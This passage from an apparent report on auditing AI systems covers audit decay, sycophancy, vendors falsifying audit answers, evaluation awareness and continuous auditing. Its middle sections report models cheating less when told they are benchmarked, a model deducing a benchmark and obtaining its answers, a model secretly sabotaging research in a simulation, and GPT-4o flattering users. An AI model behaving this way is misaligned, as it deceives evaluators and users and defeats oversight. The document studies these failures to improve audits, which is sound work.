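A product can also get worse while the model and its API stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool in March and April 2026 to three changes in the surrounding software. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep its answers short. The instruction to keep answers short had passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic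 had undone all three changes by 20 April. An audit of the underlying model would have remained accurate throughout, but it would have been of limited use to a programmer using the faulty tool.

### Failures that nobody tested for

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

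According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test for it. The user trial was a poor substitute because it relied partly on whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI thinks probably made the problem worse. This is another example of feedback, since users' reactions to earlier answers helped shape later ones.

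The faulty version was in use for about five days. An auditor who checked the system on one random day of the year would have had roughly a 1% chance of encountering that version, and even then she could have approved it if she had no test for flattery.

Auditors also miss cases that are too rare to appear in their tests. A data scientist told Brecker and colleagues about a healthcare system that used people's steps to detect certain illnesses. It did well in testing but later failed on a user whose rare illness affected walking in a different way. The developers hadn't thought of that illness, so they couldn't easily have written a test for it, and at first they blamed the device that recorded the steps.

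The choice of criterion can also hide a weakness. Epic's newer sepsis model scored 0.90 at Emory when Wong and colleagues judged it once per hospital stay, but 0.76 when they judged each of its frequent predictions separately. The 0.90 reflects how well the model eventually picks out the right patients, while the 0.76 is closer to what a nurse can learn from a score at any given moment.

### How long does a yearly audit stay current?

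A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each change makes the last audit report out of date. The chance that no change has happened t years after the audit is e^(−λt). Averaged over the year until the next audit, the share of the time for which the report describes the current system is

(1 − e^(−λ)) / λ

With six changes a year, the report is accurate for an average of about 17% of the year, or two months. The chance that it is still accurate when the next audit begins is about 1 in 400. Six is plausible for a popular product, since OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT.

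But most changes may not matter to the audit. If only one in ten is material, λ is 0.6, and the report holds about 75% of the time and has a 55% chance of still holding at the next audit.

| Changes a year | Basis for the rate | Share of the year that the report is current |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Assumed, if every change counts | 17% |
| 2.2 | Suspected changes at Fireworks | 40% |
| 0.86 | Average for the 189 endpoints | 67% |
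| 0.6 | Assumed, if one change in ten is material | 75% |

The share of changes that are material therefore matters a great deal, and it is the least well-known number. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how large a change in an AI system should be before an auditor has to re-examine it. The 0.86 and 2.2 in the table count any change the researchers could detect, so the rates of material change at those endpoints are probably lower. But the figures leave out changes in the vendor's software, the applicants and the recruiters.

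A figure of 75% means that someone who consults the report on a random day has a one in four chance of relying on a conclusion that no longer holds, usually with no way of knowing.

The model assumes that changes are independent and equally likely at any time of year. If the six changes came exactly two months apart and the audit fell at a random point between two of them, the report would be current for an average of only about 8% of the year. If all six came on one random day, the average would be half the year.

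The model also assumes that the audit is instantaneous and correct. If the auditor takes two months to publish her findings, the share over the following year falls from 17% to 6%, or from 75% to 68% if one change in ten is material. Gradual drift would reduce these figures further. Reversals, such as OpenAI's restoration of the old GPT-4o, would raise them by making earlier reports accurate again.

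### Can the auditee just stop changing things?

Companies can try to keep an audit's conclusions current by freezing the audited system. Many providers let customers request a dated version of a model, and the evidence suggests that this can work. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found no suspected changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints in the equivalent of 6.9 years of observation. As with the 300 test CVs that produced no mix-ups, this doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If changes arrive at random, the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.43 a year. The researchers did detect a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, so a customer needs to keep the same provider as well as the same version of the model.

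The ranking tool's vendor should probably freeze its model where possible, so that it can choose when to switch and arrange a new test beforehand. But providers eventually retire old versions, and a frozen model misses improvements, including fixes for newly discovered attacks.

An audit's conclusions can also go out of date when the model stays the same, because the conditions it operates in change. If Instacart had refused to retrain its model in March 2020, the audit would still have described the right software, but customers would have kept getting bad predictions. Several of the experts Brecker and colleagues interviewed said that organisations usually avoid retraining because they fear unwanted changes. Brecker and colleagues argue that regulators and assessors are too comfortable with systems that aren't retrained, which can stop meeting requirements as conditions change. The interviews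 took place in 2022 and record opinions, not failure rates, but Instacart's experience supports the argument.

A second reply is that much of what auditors examine changes slowly. Brundage and colleagues think a review once or twice a year is enough for a developer's governance, safety culture, security and procedures for handling incidents. They would review training runs, new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring to track a model's behaviour through its API, its settings and how people use it. This division seems sensible, though a takeover or redundancies can change a company's safety culture well before the next yearly review.

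### Which conclusions last

The lifespan of a conclusion depends on what the auditor claimed. For the ranking tool:

| Claim | What could make it out of date | How long it is likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| In March, women reached the shortlist at 0.85 times the men's rate | Nothing, unless someone finds an error in the records | Indefinitely |
| The vendor has a manager with the authority to stop an unfair release | Reorganisation, a sale or staff leaving | Often a year or more |
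| This version of the model follows instructions hidden in a CV | A new version or a filter around the model | As long as the vendor keeps the same version and setup |
| Nobody can manipulate this version with hidden instructions | One new method of attack | Unpredictable, even if the vendor changes nothing |
| The scores predict who will do the job well | Changes in the job, the applicants or how they write CVs | Perhaps years, but a sudden shock could end it in days |
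| The tool meets the four-fifths benchmark today | A change to the model, its instructions, the applicants or the length of the shortlist | Possibly only days or weeks |

A claim that a system can fail in a certain way tends to last longer than a claim that it can't, because one new attack can disprove the second claim. Claims about a fixed version of a model also last longer than claims about what happens to its users, which depends on far more than the model.

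Brecker and colleagues conclude that assessors should set a validity period for each AI system rather than use a standard one, such as three years. It would be even better to set a period for each claim and state the assumptions that must remain true for the claim to hold (its validity conditions). A yearly review may be enough to confirm that the vendor's manager still has the power to stop a release, but a claim that the tool meets the four-fifths benchmark should lapse as soon as the employer makes its shortlist much shorter.

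## Can an AI system behave differently when it is being audited?

An audit result can be misleading, even if nobody has changed the system since, if the system behaves differently for the auditor than for customers. The owner may give the auditor a better version of the system, or better answers, than customers get. The model may also respond to signs of a test, even if the owner is honest. An auditor has to deal with these problems separately, because an honest owner may not know that its model recognises tests.

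In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel engines to switch on full emissions controls only during official tests. Researchers who measured the cars on the road had found nitrogen oxide emissions up to 35 times the US limit. The laboratory readings were accurate, but they did not reflect how much the cars emitted in traffic. People at Volkswagen wrote the software to recognise the test, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

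*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example of an owner changing what regulators see. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, run the same searches and deleted what it found, instead of filtering out scams systematically. The regulators therefore saw an unusually clean sample.

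### How few false answers it takes

Suppose the auditor sends the ranking tool's vendor 400 CVs, half from men and half from women. To pass, the women's shortlisting rate must be no more than four percentage points below the men's. The tool shortlists 40 of the men and 26 of the women, a gap of seven points. If the vendor falsifies six of the 400 answers to report 32 women shortlisted, the gap falls to four points and the tool passes.

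Godinot and colleagues prove that the minimum number of false answers is the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group, here 0.03 × 200 = 6. An audit that includes few women is therefore especially easy to falsify.

The vendor could also answer honestly and change the model after the audit. If the new model gave the same answers to those 400 CVs, repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the change. Answers to one set of questions don't determine the answers to any others. Suppose 1,000 women might apply, and the auditor asks about 500 of them and finds that the tool shortlists 100. From these results alone, the tool could shortlist none of the other 500 or all of them, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. A confidence interval would be much narrower, but it assumes that the tool treats the untested women much like the tested ones, and a vendor who knows which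 CVs the auditor used can make that assumption false.

### What manipulation-resistant audits can prove

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, worked out what an auditor would need to rule out such a switch. Let μ(h) be the gap between groups under model h, and let μ̂ be the auditor's estimate. Her questions are manipulation-proof, to within a margin ε, if

|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε

for every model h that the company could adopt without contradicting its earlier answers. The company may still change its model, but not in a way that makes the estimate badly wrong.

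An auditor can work out how a tool treats cases she hasn't tested if she knows enough about the kind of model the company uses. Suppose she knows that the tool shortlists everyone with at least a certain number of years' experience, counted in whole years from 0 to 40. She can find the cut-off with at most six questions by halving the range each time. Those answers determine the tool's decision in every other case, because any change would contradict one of them or require a different kind of tool.

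So the guarantee depends on the auditor knowing the family of possible models and on the company using only models from that family. Yan and Zhang also assume that the auditor knows the mix of people the model will assess and that the company's answers during the audit are genuine. They found the strategy that needs the fewest questions in the worst case, but it takes too much computation for large problems, so they designed a more practical approximation.

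Modern models can fit many more patterns of answers than a simple rule like an experience cut-off. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a company's models can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions protects better than random sampling against the company switching models after the audit, because each answer reveals nothing certain about the next. Random sampling can still estimate how an honest company's model behaves, but choosing questions more cleverly can't turn that estimate into a guarantee about a dishonest company.

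Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how large the remaining risk is. If N is the number of decisions that a company could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number of cases the auditor checks, and s is the size of the larger group, the company can always widen the gap by at least

(N − B) / s

when N is greater than B. Take 1,000 men, of whom the tool shortlists 200, and 1,000 women, of whom it shortlists 160. The vendor could widen the gap by accepting any of the 800 rejected men or rejecting any of the 160 accepted women, so N is 960. Even if the auditor chooses the best 400 cases to check, the gap could later grow by 56 points, from 4 to 60.

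This is a worst case, and the employer would notice at least 400 extra men on the shortlist. When the researchers tested ordinary types of model, the gap grew by less than the theoretical maximum. Checking more cases reduced the possible damage but did not eliminate it.

Other researchers have focused on false answers given during the audit. The auditor can check for these if she already knows some of the true answers, for instance because she submitted ten of the CVs earlier as an ordinary customer. If the vendor can't tell which ten they are, and six of the 400 answers are false, she has only about a 14% chance of catching one.

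A 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues describes a way to improve the auditor's chances of detecting manipulation by hiding the audit inside a larger set. The vendor has to assess, say, 2,000 CVs and commit to its answers. The auditor then uses a cryptographic technique to retrieve 400 of those answers without revealing which. A vendor that falsified just enough answers to bring the gap across the whole set down to the limit would fail about half the time, because random samples vary. If it falsified 70 answers to remove the gap entirely, it would still fail roughly one time in eight, and the auditor's chance of catching a false answer would rise to 30%. In experiments on three datasets, the method often about doubled the chance of detection. It did little where the smallest group made up only 8% of the data, even with 50 known answers. It also requires someone with the power to make the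 vendor cooperate.

Related methods have their own conditions:

- Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, let the auditor compare the company's answers with a labelled dataset of her own. She has to keep her expectations private, because a company that knows them can always choose answers that look both fair and plausible. They also have to be accurate enough that she doesn't accuse an honest company.
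- *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) compares the answers given to auditors with a second, imperfect source. In one experiment it detected manipulation 70% of the time with 127 cross-checks among 750 queries. Detection becomes impossible if the company can influence how the auditor matches the two sources.
- Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, look for the kinds of cases in which groups fare differently, without reconstructing the whole model. Their guarantee against a dishonest owner requires the chance of a false answer to stay below one half.

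Most of this work concerns yes-or-no decisions and gaps between groups. It is much less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether an AI agent would sabotage its user's work.

### How well do models recognise tests?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues, from the research training programme MATS and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, published the first systematic measurement of it in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split evenly between tests and real use, and also between chats and agent tasks. They asked nine leading models which transcripts came from tests.

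As with the sepsis models, a score of 0.5 means random guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Two human reviewers did better, scoring 0.996 on agent tasks and 0.81 on chats, where the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77. The models also guessed "test" too often.

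Newer models are generally better at recognising evaluations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, with scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest at each of the three companies whose closed models were compared. Claude Opus 4.6's top score of 0.89 can't be compared directly with the 2025 results, because Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 0.76 on this test. The choice of transcripts and the wording of the question both affect the score. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months.

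These studies ask the model directly, so they measure what it can recognise, not what it notices unprompted. Anthropic has tried to measure unprompted recognition by looking inside its models during simulated audits. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the internal evidence linked recognition of a test to a particular choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little about whether recognising the test made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

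### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

AI systems sometimes behave differently when they are being audited, and the clearest recent example comes from an informal experiment. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that offered an obvious opportunity to cheat, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used one task, so it is better evidence that the effect can occur than of how common it is.

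A model that recognizes a test can also distort the measurement of its ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers. An auditor who didn't read the transcripts could have mistaken this for skill at research.

Other evidence suggests a smaller or different effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a "compliance gap" above 1%, meaning a difference in how readily they complied with requests when they thought they were being observed and when they didn't. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests.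 Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a substantial one, and giving it the wrong purpose moved the results in the opposite direction. A model may therefore fail a safety test because it has misinterpreted the test's purpose.

When a model says it suspects a test and then misbehaves, the suspicion may not be the cause. In a simulation in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test (58%) and in four of the other eight (50%). With so few runs, that difference is too small to be good evidence that suspicion affected its behavior.

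A model can recognise a test without intending to deceive. Test scenarios are often tidier than real ones, and models learn about evaluations from their training data, so a model may notice that it is being tested. To establish deception, an auditor would also need evidence that recognition changed the model's behaviour and that the model was trying to mislead someone. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work suggesting that knowledge of evaluations may make models safer without their mentioning it. A test that makes a model unusually careful, for whatever reason, still gives a misleading picture of how it behaves in ordinary use.

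### Does it matter who is asking?

A model's behaviour can depend on who is asking as well as on the task. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, on how models treat different users. They used 280 real or invented identities in four equal groups: prominent AI figures, made-up people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Two Claude Sonnet models saw these names and email addresses while predicting their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimating whether they could solve hard problems, grading answers, and handling requests that might be harmful.

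The average effects were small. Compared with ordinary users, prominent AI figures made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it predicted and 1.5 points less confident of solving a hard problem. Claude also gave grades 0.11 points lower out of 10 and reasoned more often before answering, but its average refusal rate didn't change.

Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its predictions of its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious when the user was identified as the linguist Emily Bender. The researchers then compared Askell with a few control identities on 24 models from six families, using only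 the self-prediction and grading tasks. Confidence was lower with Askell in 22 of the 24 models, and the difference was statistically significant in 16.

The models seldom mentioned any of this in their written reasoning. In the main experiment, another model checked 14,066 trials and found explicit mentions of who the user was in 0.84% and of being tested in 1.5%. One reason is that the effect doesn't depend on written reasoning, since confidence still fell when the researchers turned reasoning off. The researchers also had only summaries of the Sonnet models' reasoning, which may have left out some mentions. Most newer models mentioned the user less often than older ones, but their behaviour still shifted.

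Zhong and colleagues saw nothing obviously harmful in these shifts. But because of them, a well-known safety researcher who audits a system under her own name might get slightly different results than a customer would. Tests with invented names could also miss such effects.

### What auditors can do

More realistic tests give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. One approach takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that traditional tests of whether models behave as intended produced signs of evaluation awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often as real use. The rate in simulated conversations was far closer to that in real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests of Gemini agents in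 which more realistic settings, with fewer nudges to misbehave, cut measured sabotage almost to zero. Some of the earlier sabotage may therefore have been caused by the test.

Even realistic tests can contain clues that they are tests. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real conversations and found that the style of the model that wrote the original messages still affected how much the conversations seemed like tests. Developers often check realism by counting how often a model mentions being tested. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the rate in most of the safety tests was about the same as in ordinary use. That is encouraging, but the count misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

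An auditor can also test without warning through an ordinary customer account. This is the closest equivalent to measuring Volkswagen's cars on the road, and it helps with both dishonest owners and models that react to obvious tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking" (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reviewing random interactions doesn't let people anticipate new problems. He is right that an auditor can't wait for a rare and serious failure to turn up in a sample, so unannounced sampling is better used to check the results of deliberate tests than to replace them.

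An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it recognizes a test even when it doesn't say so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six openly available models they examined. At least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign of evaluation awareness, and the internal signal was a poor predictor of which replies would show it.

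An auditor can go further by altering the internal signal and repeating the test. Researchers tried this on a model they had trained to write code differently during evaluations. When they shifted its internal state towards "real use", it showed less of its evaluation behaviour. The result is promising, but an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know beforehand what the hidden difference is, and strong interventions can make a model's output useless.

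Auditors can check all these methods against records of ordinary use, as long as neither the vendor nor the model can alter those records. An auditor of the ranking tool could compare how it treats her test CVs with how it treats similar real applicants. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the test, even if she couldn't tell whether the vendor, the model or unrealistic CVs had caused it. These records exist only once people have started using the system, so they can't inform the decision about whether to release it.

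Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. An auditor in that position could still report how the model behaved in the tests, as long as she didn't present that behavior as evidence of how the model would treat customers.

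## How does continuous auditing work, and what can it not do?

In continuous auditing, software repeatedly collects and assesses records of ordinary use while a system is in service. These records show how the system behaves when nobody is testing it. A yearly auditor would have passed the ranking tool in March, but a continuous auditor would still have been receiving its logs in September, when recruiters shortened their list and the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates fell to 0.64.

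ETSI (2026), the European standards body, announced its standard for this in January.

### How the ETSI cycle works

Under ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a company first turns its duties into numbers that software can check. For the ranking tool, the cycle would go like this:

- **Scoping.** The vendor lists every requirement that applies to the tool. If two conflict, the law prevails over official European standards, which prevail over the vendor's own policies.
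- **Operationalisation.** The vendor names the risks behind each requirement and chooses metrics for them. "Avoid unwanted bias" might become "women's shortlisting rate is at least 0.8 times men's". The vendor must justify the threshold, say how often it will measure the ratio and decide how long to keep the evidence.
- **Collecting evidence.** Software gathers the logs, settings and test results, and calculates the ratio.
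- **Assessment.** The software compares the ratio with 0.8.
- **Reporting.** It issues a status, such as compliant or non-compliant, with links to the evidence.
- **Follow-up.** The vendor corrects any fault, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

A new round of assessment starts on a set date, when the vendor deploys a new version, or when something looks wrong, such as a sudden fall in performance. The standard also lets a vendor's software query the assessment results of its suppliers. That would help the ranking tool's vendor, which rents its language model from an AI company, but only if that company makes its results available.

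ETSI illustrates the cycle with two invented companies. One sells an assistant that summarises customer-support tickets and might reveal personal data. Every week, and after each deployment, the company's software scans logs and sampled answers for names, email addresses and phone numbers. It finds apparent personal data in 0.3% of outputs, which is below the 0.5% threshold, so the status is "conformant". At 100,000 outputs a month, that would be 300 apparent leaks a month. Some would be false positives, which is partly why the threshold isn't zero. But a customer who saw only the word "conformant" might well think that no data had leaked.

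The other company forecasts demand for an online shop. Every day its software calculates the Population Stability Index, a common measure of drift:

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of the training data that falls in category i, and aᵢ is that category's share now. The result is 0.27, above the threshold of 0.20, so the system becomes "non-conformant (temporary)" and the company gets eight days to retrain the model. The example leaves open whether the shop should rely on the forecasts in the meantime.

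The same index would detect some changes that affect the ranking tool and miss others. If the share of applicants with two-column CVs rises from 10% to 30%, the index is also 0.27 and the alarm goes off. If it rises only to 20%, the index is 0.08, which counts as stable, although the tool's error rate has risen from 3.8% to 5.6%. When recruiters shorten their list, the index doesn't change, because the applicants are the same. A drift alarm is therefore a useful prompt to investigate, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the tool still works.

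### What the system has to record

Auditing software can assess only what somebody recorded. For a system in use, ETSI's list of evidence includes logs, the model weights loaded, inputs and outputs, settings, incident reports and records of changes. For each applicant, the ranking tool would need to record the time, the version of the model and its instructions, the score, the cut-off and what the recruiter did. To compare men and women, the employer also needs to know each applicant's sex, which it should store where neither the model nor the recruiters can access it.

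Developers often don't record this kind of information. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied 85 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. All 85 showed some concern for responsible AI. The researchers found 5,733 places where the code used specialist tools for privacy, fairness, explanation or safety. Privacy tools accounted for 89.3% of these and fairness tools for 2.1%. Developers commonly logged a model's accuracy, but not measures of fairness between groups.

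Commercial products may have better logs than these GitHub projects, but the average project may well log less, since these had at least considered responsible AI. Foalem and colleagues also proposed a list of what developers should log and asked practitioners about it. Only 22 people replied, 0.8% of those invited, so the survey is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole would accept.

How long to keep the logs is also hard to decide. In ETSI's example of the support assistant, the company keeps its evidence for 180 days. An employer that did the same would delete applicants' scores before those it hired had their first annual review, so it could never check whether the scores predicted good work. Keeping everything for years would allow that check, but would also create a large store of personal data that someone could steal or misuse.

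### How often to review each part

For the ranking tool, the mix of periodic, event-driven and automated reviews that Brundage and colleagues recommend would look something like this:

| What the auditor reviews | When | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's governance | Once or twice a year | Can the responsible manager still stop a release? |
| A new model, new instructions or a serious complaint | When it happens | Did the vendor rerun the fairness tests before the release? |
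| Shortlisting rates, CV formats and the length of the shortlist | Automatically, all the time | Has any figure left its agreed range? |

Brundage and colleagues would decide how often to check something by considering how fast it changes, how much a change could affect the risk, and how uncertain the auditor is. The filter that removes hidden instructions from CVs may change only once a year, for example, but it deserves frequent checks because applicants could exploit a fault in it the same day.

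Someone also has to combine the evidence from the different reviews. Brundage and colleagues give that job to a lead auditor, who coordinates any specialists as well. Without a lead auditor, the person who interviews the vendor's managers in January may never learn that the software has raised three alarms since.

### Certificates that lapse

Frequent reviews don't help much if the certificate on the vendor's website stays the same whatever the reviewers find. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions under which it is valid. If a condition is no longer met, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone has reviewed the change. Brundage and colleagues cite aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if its activities change enough to break the approval's conditions.

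The ranking tool's certificate might remain valid only while the vendor keeps the same model and instructions, the employer shortlists between 15% and 25% of applicants, and the logs keep arriving. The employer shortlisted 18.7% of applicants in March but 5.6% in September, so the certificate would have lapsed before anyone calculated the women's ratio. A lapse would mean that nobody should still rely on the March result, but it wouldn't prove that the tool had become unfair.

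ETSI describes an automated version called a "living certificate". The certifier's software reads a constant stream of evidence from the provider and can renew or revoke the certificate by itself. The provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certifier for the software that makes the decision.

The hard part is deciding which changes should count. Srivastava suggests recording, for each piece of evidence, which parts of the system it depends on and how heavily. The effect of a change then depends on its size and on that dependence:

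| Size of the change | Evidence depends heavily on the changed part | Evidence depends on it somewhat | Evidence barely depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A person checks the evidence | Keep the evidence | Keep the evidence |
| Minor | Run the test again | A person checks the evidence | Keep the evidence |
| Major | Stop relying on the evidence | Run the test again | A person checks the evidence |

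Evidence awaiting a new test can support the existing approval only until a deadline, and it can't justify giving the system more authority. Once the evidence no longer counts, the claim it supported becomes unresolved. For example, if the vendor moves to an entirely new language model, the fairness test result no longer counts because it depends heavily on the model. The change doesn't affect the record of who can stop a release.

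This is more sensible than repeating the whole audit after every edit, but a material change, such as the new line about "recent experience" in the instructions, might be classified as only a patch. Srivastava acknowledges that the scheme doesn't handle many small patches that add up, and presents the table as an illustrative default rather than a tested rule. The vendor would also prefer conditions that rarely lapse, so the auditor should make the final decision on them.

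### Why repeated tests give false alarms

The simplest continuous audit compares each month's ratio with 0.8. Suppose the tool's underlying ratio stays at 0.85 all year, 1,000 men and 800 women apply each month, and the employer shortlists about 20% of the men. The monthly ratio would still fall below 0.8 by chance about 27% of the time, so a certificate that lapsed whenever this happened would lapse about three times a year. ETSI's standard requires companies to identify sources of uncertainty in their measurements, but it sets no limit on false alarms from repeated checks.

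An auditor could instead wait for a result that is significant at the usual 5% level. But with 12 independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

So a tool with no fault would fail at least one test in 46% of years. With weekly tests, the figure is 93%. If the auditor retests all the data collected so far each month, the results overlap and the figure falls to about 20%, which is still four times the rate she intended.

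She could make each monthly test stricter by dividing the 5% by 12, which works as long as she decides on the number of tests beforehand. But continuous auditing is attractive because she can check whenever new data arrives and act as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

### A test that allows constant checking

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, designed a test that stays valid however often the auditor checks the results. Before seeing each result, an imaginary sceptic bets that the system is unfair. Large winnings are evidence of unfairness.

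In a simplified version, the sceptic starts with a wealth of 1. The decisions arrive in pairs, one about a man and one about a woman. Let M be 1 if the tool approves the man and 0 if it doesn't, and let W be the same for the woman. After each pair,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + 0.2 × (M − W))

The sceptic's wealth grows by 20% if the tool approves only the man, shrinks by 20% if it approves only the woman, and stays the same if it treats them alike. The auditor raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

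The number 20 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms. If the tool approves men and women at the same rate, M − W averages zero and the bets are fair, so the sceptic's average wealth stays at 1. Suppose the sceptic stops on reaching 20. Wealth can't go below zero, so the average must be at least 20 times the chance of reaching 20. But no stopping rule can raise the average above 1 when the bets are fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however long the test runs. This result is called Ville's inequality.

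How fast the test finds a real difference depends on the approval rates. Suppose the tool approves 60% of men and 50% of women. It approves only the man in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs, and only the woman in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Because the sceptic's wealth multiplies, it is easier to follow its logarithm, which grows on average by

0.3 × ln 1.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0101

per pair. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, and 3.0 divided by 0.0101 is about 300 pairs. Luck matters a lot, though. About half of such audits would raise the alarm within 230 pairs, but roughly one in ten would need more than 600.

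A stake of 0.2 happens to suit this gap. If the rates were 55% and 50%, the sceptic's gains and losses would roughly cancel out, so the wealth wouldn't grow steadily towards 20. A stake of 0.1 would restore the growth, but the alarm would take about 1,200 pairs, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the wait. An auditor doesn't know the gap beforehand, so Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each pair based on the results so far. Their stake can also turn negative, which means betting that the tool favours women.

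The alarm shows only that the two rates differ. Rates of 60% and 50% give a ratio of 0.83, which passes the four-fifths test. To test for a ratio below 0.8, the auditor could replace M − W with 0.8M − W, which averages zero or less for any tool that meets the benchmark. But this version can be very slow when the employer shortlists few people. At September's rates of 6.6% and 4.25%, even the best fixed stake would need about 4,600 pairs on average, or nearly six months of applications. (The calculation also treats each decision as independent, which isn't quite true of a shortlist with a fixed number of places.)

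The alarm is slow because one month's data can show only a little. September's ratio of 0.64 rests on only 34 shortlisted women, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.96. The ratio describes what happened to September's applicants, but the auditor needs the test if she wants to know whether the process will keep producing such ratios.

The fixed stake of 0.2 is slow to detect a tool that starts out fair and changes later, because the sceptic gradually loses money while the tool is fair. After 1,000 pairs with both rates at 50%, the wealth would typically be about 0.00004. If the rates then changed to 60% and 50%, the alarm would take about 1,300 more pairs, compared with 300 if the rates had been different from the start. The adjustable stake loses much less because it shrinks while the tool is fair. Another solution is to restart the bet every month and sound the alarm when the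 wealth reaches 240, which is 12 times the usual threshold of 20. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5% a year, and the test finds the change in about 540 pairs, which is less than a month's applications.

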